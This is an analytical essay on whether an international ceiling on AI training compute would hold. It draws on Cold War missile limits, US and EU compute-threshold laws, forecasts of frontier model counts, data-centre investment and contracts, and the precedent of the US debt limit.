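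The Pentagon's existing five-year plan included 1,450 MIRVed missiles for 1983, according to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt: 600 Minuteman III, 154 MX, 480 Poseidon and 216 Trident. The accord's limit of 1,320 therefore required a 9% cut from the plan, while the accord put "essentially no constraint" on planned delivery vehicles. Sloss said the 1,320 figure "appears designed to accommodate planned U.S. programs". Aviation Week (1974) wrote that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated", and reported in the same issue that Washington would press ahead with the MX. The ceiling can't have led to the MX and Trident if officials had already planned more missiles than it allowed.

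Ford nonetheless used the ceiling to argue for paying for them. At the Security Council meeting he said that the government now had to "fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". That evening a reporter asked whether he would stay below the ceiling or try to reach it. Ford answered that the United States had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling" and that his budget would aim at it, according to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974). The accord created no such obligation. Joint Chiefs chairman General George Brown also favoured a build-up within the limits, according to Papers Past's *U.S. view of Vladivostok*.

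According to the minutes, the argument was also useful because officials expected Congress to cut the defence budget. Kissinger warned that Moscow might stall if it thought the Americans couldn't pay for their permitted forces, and that Congress would be "buying perceived inferiority" if it refused to fund them. He wanted at least the $95 billion that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had requested, while the budget office wanted about $93 billion. The ceiling helped to protect existing programmes from cuts. It is harder to show that it added anything, because Schlesinger attributed his request to inflation and, according to the fact sheet, the accord "requires no additional programs".

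The administration expected to spend more without an accord. According to a White House (1975) memorandum, Ford asked in August for a separate budget within a week in case the talks failed. But a plan drawn up as a bargaining threat is weak evidence of what Congress would have funded. The American total also did not rise to the ceiling of 2,400. It was 17 lower in 1979 than in the 1974 fact sheet, which counts against the simplest form of the charge that the high ceiling licensed a build-up.

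### What the Soviet figures show

The Soviet conversion to MIRVs also predates Vladivostok. Engineers began work on all three main missiles in 1969 and 1970, after military and industrial leaders disputed whether to protect their missiles better. In interviews for the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials recalled fears that the United States was preparing a first strike. The accuracy programme began later, in 1976. A limit on launchers may have made it more attractive, but the engineers would have had reason to correct the first versions' poor accuracy anyway.

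The best evidence that the ceilings licensed a build-up comes from the heaviest missiles. At Vladivostok the Americans proposed a limit of 200 on those with MIRVs. Kissinger told the Security Council that the Soviet side said it planned no more than that, but that its generals would not give up the right to have more. By 1983 the Soviet Union had 278. The Soviets may have given the earlier assurance as a bargaining tactic, or they may have expanded their plans because the accord permitted it.

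Soviet forces also came very close to the limit of 820 on land-based MIRVed missiles. SALT II counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs, even if it carried a single warhead, and by that rule Podvig's figures come to 818 in each year from 1984 to 1986. That total is consistent with a government that wanted more missiles but obeyed the limit, or with one that wanted fewer but built up to its entitlement.

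After Reagan abandoned the treaty, the number fell to 811 in 1987 and 744 in 1990, as new missiles replaced old ones. It should have risen if the limit had been holding back a larger programme, so a large suppressed programme seems less likely, at least by then. The fall doesn't prove that the ceiling had drawn the force upwards, since Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also short of money and negotiating deeper cuts with Washington.

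### When would a compute ceiling become a target?

A compute ceiling could act as a target if governments treated the permitted amount as a measure of national standing. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP when the largest American run was 5 × 10^27 and the largest Chinese one 10^27. A Chinese official could then argue, as Ford did, that the country must be able to use its full allowance. The argument would change something only if the state paid for the run or directed a company to carry it out. A company spending its own money has little reason to train at 10^28 just because it is legal, when a smaller run would serve its customers as well.

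Rivals would also need to know how far each side was below the limit. They could count missile silos from space, but developers seldom disclose their training compute. Verification would remove some of that secrecy. If inspectors reported the size of each country's largest run, they would allow the same kind of comparison that made a shortfall in missiles embarrassing. They could avoid this by reporting only that every run was below the ceiling.

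The incentive to build up also depends on what the ceiling counts. The missile limits applied to each country's total stock, so every new missile used up part of an allowance. A training ceiling applies to each run separately, so a developer could do any number of runs just below it. A national cap on AI chips would be more like the missile limits. Under such a cap, a government that expected later cuts might fill its quota early to bargain from a higher number.

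Competition could shift to things the ceiling doesn't limit, even if nobody treated the ceiling as a target. Soviet designers fitted two more warheads to a missile that counted as one, and AI developers already have comparable ways to get more from a training run of fixed size. Wanting a better model than the ceiling would otherwise allow is enough reason for a developer to use them.

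## What happened to the 10^26 thresholds in domestic law?

Domestic AI law is a closer comparison than missiles or nuclear tests. Several American laws and bills use a training-compute threshold that was above every known model when the government first adopted it. President Biden chose 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and the first model known to exceed it came out 16 months later. California then kept the number but imposed lighter duties. No developer had to stop training, because crossing any of these thresholds only triggers duties.

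### The first threshold

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training or planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it did in tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The main threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

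The order's reporting section gives no reason for choosing 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* groups this threshold with proposals for one above existing systems, which would cover only future models that may be more dangerous. When the Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules in September 2024, it wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that no more than 15 companies, all well-resourced, were above the limits for models and computing clusters.

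The department estimated that reporting would take these companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. At $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million. A single training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $98 million at Grok 4's training cost per FLOP.

The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the threshold regularly. The department proposed keeping 10^26 but said later updates might limit how many more companies had to report, which suggests it expected to raise the threshold. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before any known model had exceeded the threshold.

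### The crossing

Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset, came out in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. At the trend rate of fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would have reached 10^26 FLOP in March 2024, 11 months before Grok 3's release.

Training began well before the release. Epoch AI uses 100 days as a typical length for the largest runs, based partly on Grok 3. If that figure is right, xAI started training by early November 2024, about a year after Biden signed the order and while companies still had to report such runs.

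The Department of Commerce took over ten months to propose its rule. In California, 19 months passed between the introduction of the first bill with a 10^26 threshold, SB 1047, and the signing of its successor, SB 53. During those 19 months, the largest training runs passed 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Headroom factor at the time | Main duties | Who could revise the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
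| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 | 5 | Report training plans, security and test results | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | 10^25 | 0.2 | Evaluate models, secure them and report incidents | European Commission |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | 2 | Yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours | State agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | 0.2 | Publish safety information, report incidents within 15 days | Legislature, with yearly advice |

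The factors for 2024 use Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The factor for SB 53 uses Grok 4.

### What lawmakers did afterwards

California kept the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven months after Grok 3 came out. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, according to the National Law Review.

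The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, these companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The revenue test exempts a start-up that has raised enough money for a large run but doesn't yet sell much. It also keeps the number of heavily regulated companies small as training gets cheaper, without any change to the compute threshold.

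California's threshold is stricter than the one the Commerce Department proposed because it counts more of a model's training compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commerce Department's proposal applied to each training run. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for separate reinforcement learning would exceed California's threshold but could have stayed below the proposed federal one.

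SB 53 gives no agency the power to change the threshold. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them. The legislature also recognised that the threshold may leave out dangerous models. It found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation, according to the text of the law reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

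New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. It required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027, more than three years after Biden's order and almost two years after Grok 3's release.

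The federal government stopped using compute to decide which models to scrutinize. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified test of a model's hacking abilities instead. Developers can let the government examine qualifying models for 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline. This kind of test needs a finished model, so it could not replace a ceiling on training compute.

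### Did the high threshold help SB 1047?

SB 1047 is the best domestic test of the claim that a high threshold is easier to accept. The California legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold, so the threshold can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

The duties had changed much more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes how the new law dropped the yearly outside audits, allowed 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. Under the earlier bill, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model like Grok 4, which cost about $490 million to train, the maximum penalties would have been about $49 million and $147 million.

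Newsom used the high threshold as an argument against the bill, objecting in his veto message that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Opponents of a compute ceiling could make the same objection, and raising the ceiling would strengthen it.

The threshold may still have won some votes in the legislature, since an otherwise identical bill with a threshold of 10^25 might have met more resistance, but no such bill exists for comparison. SB 1047 is also weak evidence about limits that are many years away. With a headroom factor of two, leading developers could expect to cross the threshold soon, and xAI did so less than five months after the veto. Companies might fight less hard against a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP.

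### Europe started below the frontier

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a level GPT-4 had already passed, so it covered existing models from the start. By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded that threshold, according to Kumar and Manning, while only two exceeded 10^26. European regulators therefore had models to examine when the duties took effect in August 2025, whereas American officials under Biden's order had mostly plans for future runs.

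The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold. It may need to raise it, because a low threshold soon applies to many models. Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Some of these would fall outside the EU's rules, for example because their developers offer them only in China.

### How many models will exceed 10^26?

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models by projecting how much compute the AI industry will have and dividing it among models of different sizes. They assume that total AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They also assume that the largest model each year uses between 5% and 50% of that training compute.

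They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, based on past patterns. About 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to models between ten and 100 times smaller than the largest. The program draws models at random from each size range until it has used up the compute, and repeats the process 1,000 times to produce a range of outcomes.

Epoch AI instead starts by projecting the compute of the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and training length. It then estimates how many models developers will release and how their sizes will compare with the largest. The table gives cumulative counts of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

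| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| Start of 2028 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| Start of 2029 | 81 (45 to 148) | not given |
| Start of 2030 | beyond the forecast | over 200 |

The two forecasts are close for 2027, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they use the same Epoch AI dataset. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. However, this is limited evidence of accuracy because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years. Epoch AI's range is wide, from about 10 models by 2027 in its conservative scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one, and from 61 to 528 by 2030.

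The number of models publicly known to exceed 10^26 is far lower. Grok 4 and the two from April 2025 make at least three by the end of that year. Three is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and less than a third of Epoch AI's projection. GPT-6 Astra brings the total to at least four, even on the lowest rough estimate of its training compute.

The true number is probably much higher, since developers rarely disclose their training compute. But the forecasts may be too high, because they extrapolate mainly from years before GPT-5, when better models usually came from larger pre-training runs. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many models California's law covers.

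### If 10^26 had been a ceiling

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, adopted in October 2023, would have stopped Grok 3 about a year later and made Grok 4 and Astra illegal too. As a reporting threshold, the same number only required reports, which cost a small fraction of what a training run does. The lack of controversy after models crossed the threshold is therefore poor evidence that companies or governments would accept a ceiling once it started to block training runs.

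The slow pace of legislation would matter more for a ceiling than for a trigger. If the frontier passes a trigger before the trigger becomes law, the law covers existing models, which may make it more useful. But negotiators would have to set a ceiling above where they expect the frontier to be when the agreement takes effect.

Kumar and Manning expect 27 models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 9 to 56, but only three above 10^28, with an interval of zero to eight. If they are right, a ceiling of 10^28 would affect very few projects before 2029. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first model above 10^28 appears in 2028. It appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario and 2029 in the conservative one.

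Some of the ways lawmakers have limited the burden of a trigger would defeat the purpose of a ceiling. A revenue test like California's would let a well-funded start-up train a model that larger companies could not. Kumar and Manning also consider thresholds that rise with the frontier. They find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A rising ceiling would never set a final limit. If the parties reset it each year to twice the largest completed run, it would only limit growth in training compute to a doubling each year.

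Revising a ceiling would also be harder, because a fixed number becomes stricter in one way and looser in another. It applies to more models each year as developers buy more compute, which is why the Commerce Department expected to narrow its coverage. But better methods also let more capable models stay below it. CNAS estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight or nine months. At that pace, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need only about 5 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold.

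## Would a ceiling collide with gigawatt data centres already financed?

Each of the five largest AI data centres could exceed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in under six weeks. The biggest sites due by 2028 could exceed 10^28 in less than six months, but none could reach 10^29 on its own in under two years. Even under a binding ceiling, most of the chips at these sites would still be useful, because developers seem to spend only a small part of their compute on their largest training runs. The bigger risk for investors is that models would improve more slowly, which could hold back the revenue needed to pay for contracts that run into the 2030s.

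### How quickly could one site reach a ceiling?

A gigawatt supports about 714,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 40 days and 10^28 in about 400. Most of the largest sites now have faster chips. Epoch AI measures the sites' computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. The power figures exclude cooling.

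| Site | Owner | First capacity | Power (MW) | H100 equivalents | Days to 10^27 | Days to 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | October 2025 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 20 | 196 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | June 2025 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 35 | 354 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | September 2025 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 28 | 284 |
| Prometheus | Meta | October 2025 | 676 | 770,000 | 38 | 376 |
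| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | October 2025 | 636 | 769,000 | 38 | 376 |

Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In the summer, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capacity at 1,112,000 H100 equivalents and its cost at $35.8 billion. It has grown by a third since then. SpaceX's filing supports the summer capacity figure, listing about 440,000 NVIDIA processors, which would make each one 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

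These times assume that the owner devotes the whole site to one run. But Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI share Colossus 2, and a run on half of it would take twice as long. The power estimates are also rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With errors up to that size, Colossus 2 could take anywhere from 140 to 275 days to reach 10^28. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve that time.

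The largest sites under construction would reach 10^28 much sooner. In the next table, the chip figures for Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico assume the computing power per megawatt that Colossus 2 has today. Newer chips would probably deliver more.

| Site | Owner | Planned power (MW) | Expected completion | H100 equivalents | Days to 10^28 | Years to 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
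| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 | 2028 | 2.7 million | 108 | 3.0 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 | 2028 | 1.7 million | 170 | 4.7 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 | 2028 | 2.1 million | 140 | 3.8 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 | 2028 | 3.7 million | 78 | 2.1 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 | 2027 | 1.8 million | 159 | 4.3 |

Company statements are broadly consistent with these plans. Sherwood News lists 2.2 gigawatts for Amazon's Indiana site, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for New Carlisle after adding a fifth for cooling. OpenAI's Stargate programme has about seven gigawatts planned in total, at an estimated cost of more than $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

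### The money already committed

Four companies account for much of this construction. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their spending on buildings and equipment.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
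| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

The total for 2026 is $720–740 billion, up from $413 billion in 2025. Some of it is unrelated to AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending, for instance, went to parts of the company other than its cloud business. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down, and Bank of America estimates $1.16 trillion for the large cloud companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

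The companies are running short of their own cash to pay for the data centres. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Google has promised $924 billion in future purchases. It expects servers and networking equipment to last about six years, and data centres to last seven to 40 years.

A ceiling would therefore take effect while today's chips still had years of use left. On the earlier projections, training runs reach 10^28 FLOP by April 2028 and 10^29 by May 2030 if their compute triples each year. Chips installed at the end of 2026 would be about 16 months old at the first date and three and a half years old at the second. Governments would have to set a ceiling at about 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP to keep it from taking effect before those chips were six years old.

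### How much of this depends on larger training runs?

A ceiling would conflict with these data centres less than their size suggests. Developers use compute mainly for experiments, inference and the final training runs that produce the models they release. Epoch AI finds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that final runs took a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs probably take a somewhat larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

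The best recent figures come from the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the prospectus to break down the company's compute spending.

| Use of compute at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
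| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute fell from 44% to 27%, although revenue grew 14-fold. A ceiling would threaten less than the two thirds of compute in the largest category, because that category includes experiments, small models and Anthropic's own use of Claude, all of which a ceiling would allow. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much goes to final training runs.

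Prices suggest that part may be small. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion, or 2% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. The $5 billion projected earlier for a run of 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would be 10% of the same budget, and OpenAI's 2028 budget will probably be larger.

Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, Colossus 2 could still complete 18 runs of the maximum size in a year. The owner would lose only the extra value of combining them into one bigger run, and for some uses that value may be small.

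### Could inference use the freed capacity?

Demand for inference is strong enough to absorb a modest amount of spare computing capacity. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the same of her company in October (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

If a ceiling freed 10% of Anthropic's compute, the compute used to serve customers would have to grow by 37%, from 27% of the total to 37%, to use it all. Anthropic's spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate the increase would take about four and a half months. If Anthropic had to stop all training and research, which no ceiling above the frontier requires, customers would take almost a year and a half to use the freed capacity.

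This assumes that demand keeps growing when the largest runs stop growing. One reason to doubt this is that developers keep making inference cheaper. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Meta expects to run its Muse model more than ten times as efficiently within a year. If Meta succeeds, people will have to use Muse ten times as much to keep the same chips busy.

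Competition could also reduce what customers pay. Epoch AI argues that a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep an advantage, because models that run on a personal computer match the leading models in less than a year. As rivals caught up under a ceiling, the leader might still sell plenty of inference, but at a lower profit. But if its models kept improving at about half their former rate, as the central estimates suggest, it would not lose its whole advantage at once.

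SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic is some evidence that a large site can pay for itself without training its owner's next model. SpaceXAI now rents computing to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. That is slightly more than Colossus 2 had cost by August, though Anthropic also uses the older Colossus 1. But Anthropic may be training on the rented chips, so the rent doesn't show that inference alone could support the site.

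### Who would lose, and what would they do?

Developers with fixed contracts are the most exposed. Anthropic's five largest agreements with definite amounts show how hard it would be to leave.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
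| Google | at least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for breach or late delivery |

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary with what they include. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the figure in its title, while Tom's Hardware gets about $800 billion by adding minimums, maximums and estimates together. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported at least $518 billion from an earlier draft, about 80% of which Anthropic either could not cancel or would owe regardless of how much it used.

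Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five agreements will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. If revenue stayed there and all of it went to these suppliers, Anthropic would be $36 billion short each year. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand, which would cover the gap for over three and a half years. A ceiling would cause a shortfall this large only if it stopped Anthropic's growth altogether.

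A company in this position would probably shift its chips to serving customers and running experiments, cancel the SpaceXAI contract if it could, and ask governments for a higher ceiling or compensation. It might still prefer a ceiling to slowing down alone. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, which a limit on training runs would hinder less than a limit on research would.

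Cloud companies have more protection at first, since Anthropic owes Google and Amazon their minimum payments even if it doesn't use the chips. But if Anthropic ran into trouble, they could lose in several ways at once. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Meta has less protection because it builds mainly for itself. It has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029, when a ceiling of 10^28 might already be binding.

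Lenders have a growing stake too. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Large companies can repay these bonds from their other businesses. Loans whose repayment depends on one site or one tenant would be riskier, and their lenders could demand higher interest as soon as governments began to discuss a ceiling.

A ceiling would cost chip makers future orders, since their customers have already paid for most of the chips in operation. Chip makers would therefore have the clearest reason to oppose a ceiling early. NVIDIA looks more exposed than Broadcom because the NVIDIA capacity Anthropic rents, apart from the Microsoft deal, is the easiest for Anthropic to give up.

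Governments that host the sites would lose investment and tax revenue. Spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The United Arab Emirates would also have a lot to lose, since Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site there, owned by the Emirati company G42, to have the equivalent of two million H100s by 2028. Local electricity customers could face higher bills if a site closed before its owner had paid for new power lines. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but hasn't settled how this would work for computing it rents.

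China has less invested in sites of this size than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. The Horinger site would need nine months to a year for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and eight to ten years for one of 10^28. Chinese companies could link several sites or use chips abroad, but a ceiling of 10^28 would still disrupt much more American investment than Chinese. American companies could use this as an argument against signing.

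### Does a high ceiling avoid the conflict or postpone it?

A ceiling of 10^28 or 10^29 would avoid much of the conflict for sites that already exist, because their owners would have time to earn back part of their costs before the ceiling stopped any of their runs.

But companies will keep building while they wait. If the four largest spenders invest $1 trillion a year from 2027, their added investment will total about $1.3 trillion by April 2028 and $3.4 trillion by May 2030. Commitments under long-term contracts are growing even faster. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $266 billion six months later. It has since signed new minimums of about $245 billion, including leases.

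How strongly data centre owners oppose a ceiling would depend on how they expect to earn money, not only on how much they have invested. If the new data centres earn most of their money from inference and smaller models, their owners could accept a limit on the largest runs fairly easily. They would fight it if they had built the sites or borrowed against them expecting much larger runs to keep producing better models to sell.

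Share prices suggest headroom would not keep investors calm until then. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day in October after its earnings and revenue missed expectations, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors who expected a ceiling to reduce profits in 2030 could sell their shares the day governments announced it.

An early announcement would at least let companies plan for the ceiling in new contracts, for example by including a right to cancel if a training limit made the capacity less useful. Of the Anthropic deals that Tom's Hardware lists, only the SpaceXAI contract has an exit that would clearly cover such a limit, because from early 2027 ending it requires only 90 days' notice. Several of the others run until 2033 or later, well after training runs would reach a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP on the slower trend.

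## Would a fixed ceiling hold once training runs reach it?

A fixed ceiling would probably hold at first, because the first forbidden run would be only slightly larger than a legal one. The temptation to break it would grow as developers accumulated enough chips for much larger runs. The American debt limit is a discouraging precedent, since Congress has always lifted it in time to avoid a default. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is more encouraging, because it limited battleships for almost 15 years. But a navy needed years to build a battleship, while a developer with enough chips could exceed a compute ceiling in months.

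### The day the ceiling binds

The leading developer loses most when training runs reach the ceiling, because it has the chips for a larger run but isn't allowed to do one. Its followers can keep scaling up until they reach the same limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused on its own. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The leader would keep some of its advantage, because it would still have better methods and more chips.

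Each party could gain by breaking the agreement, either openly or in secret. If a country withdraws openly, it and its rivals can each put all their chips into one run, which favours the country with the most chips, currently the United States. A secret run suits a country that would lose an open race, because its rivals stay within the limit until they discover it. However, the country needs hidden chips or a convincing way to disguise the run. Even the suspicion of a secret run could end the agreement. MIRI's draft warns that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

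The gain from breaching a fixed ceiling grows as larger runs become feasible. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 10 units a year to a government that discounts the future at 20% a year, which makes all future years together worth 50. Suppose also that a run of ten times the ceiling would be worth 30 to it, and a run of 100 times the ceiling 60. If the largest feasible run triples each year, the gain from a breach rises by about 14 a year and passes 50 about three and a half years after feasible runs reach the ceiling. The government then does better by leaving, even though its aims haven't changed. With other payoffs the date would differ, but the parties would still need to raise the penalty for a breach every year or stop feasible runs from outgrowing the ceiling.

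### Who could change the number?

Any party can abandon the ceiling by withdrawing from the agreement. Raising, keeping or lowering it depends on the agreement's adjustment clause.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. The agency could also raise it if that is "safe and advisable", and he suggests provable guarantees of safety as the standard. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so on a literal reading the ceiling could only stay the same or fall. But the agency sets limits through discussion with its members, and Aguirre gives no voting rule or deadline, so it is unclear who would prevail if the United States wanted a higher limit and China refused.

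MIRI's draft lets the Director-General of its technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto, so a new threshold can't last beyond 30 days unless both agree. They also decide whether to renew the Director-General's four-year term, so either country could block the reappointment of someone who used the emergency power too freely.

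Because both the United States and China must approve any change to the ceiling, neither can raise it alone. But companies in both countries might press for an increase at the same time, and the two governments could grant it even if other countries objected. Either government could also block a reduction, and effective compute would then keep growing as methods improved. MIRI would restrict research partly to prevent that growth.

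The technical body can also exempt particular runs from the ceiling, such as those for medicine or self-driving vehicles, but either country can veto an exemption. Exemptions could reduce pressure to raise the ceiling, though they would give developers a reason to present general-purpose models as medical ones.

MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether. Researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project. MIRI leaves the details open, and a government that wanted larger runs would probably declare the conditions met sooner than other governments would.

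### Why the debt limit always rises

The debt limit caps how much the US government may borrow. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit*, Congress has permanently raised the limit, temporarily extended it or changed its definition 78 times since 1960, 49 of them under Republican presidents and 29 under Democrats. The text mentions recovery from "the recent recession", so the count probably dates from around 2011 and the true number is higher.

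The 2025 increase in the federal debt ceiling followed the usual course. Borrowing reached the limit of $36.1 trillion on 1 January, according to Brookings' *What is the federal debt ceiling?* (2017, since updated). The Treasury used special accounting measures to conserve cash. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent warned Congress that the government would probably be unable to pay all its bills on time from August. Congress raised the limit by $5 trillion, or 14%, in July.

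The US debt limit always rises because it applies after Congress has already approved the spending. It determines only whether the government may borrow to pay for that spending, so when the limit binds, lawmakers have to choose between raising it and defaulting. A compute ceiling would have the same weakness if companies had borrowed to build data centres and could repay the loans only through training runs above the ceiling.

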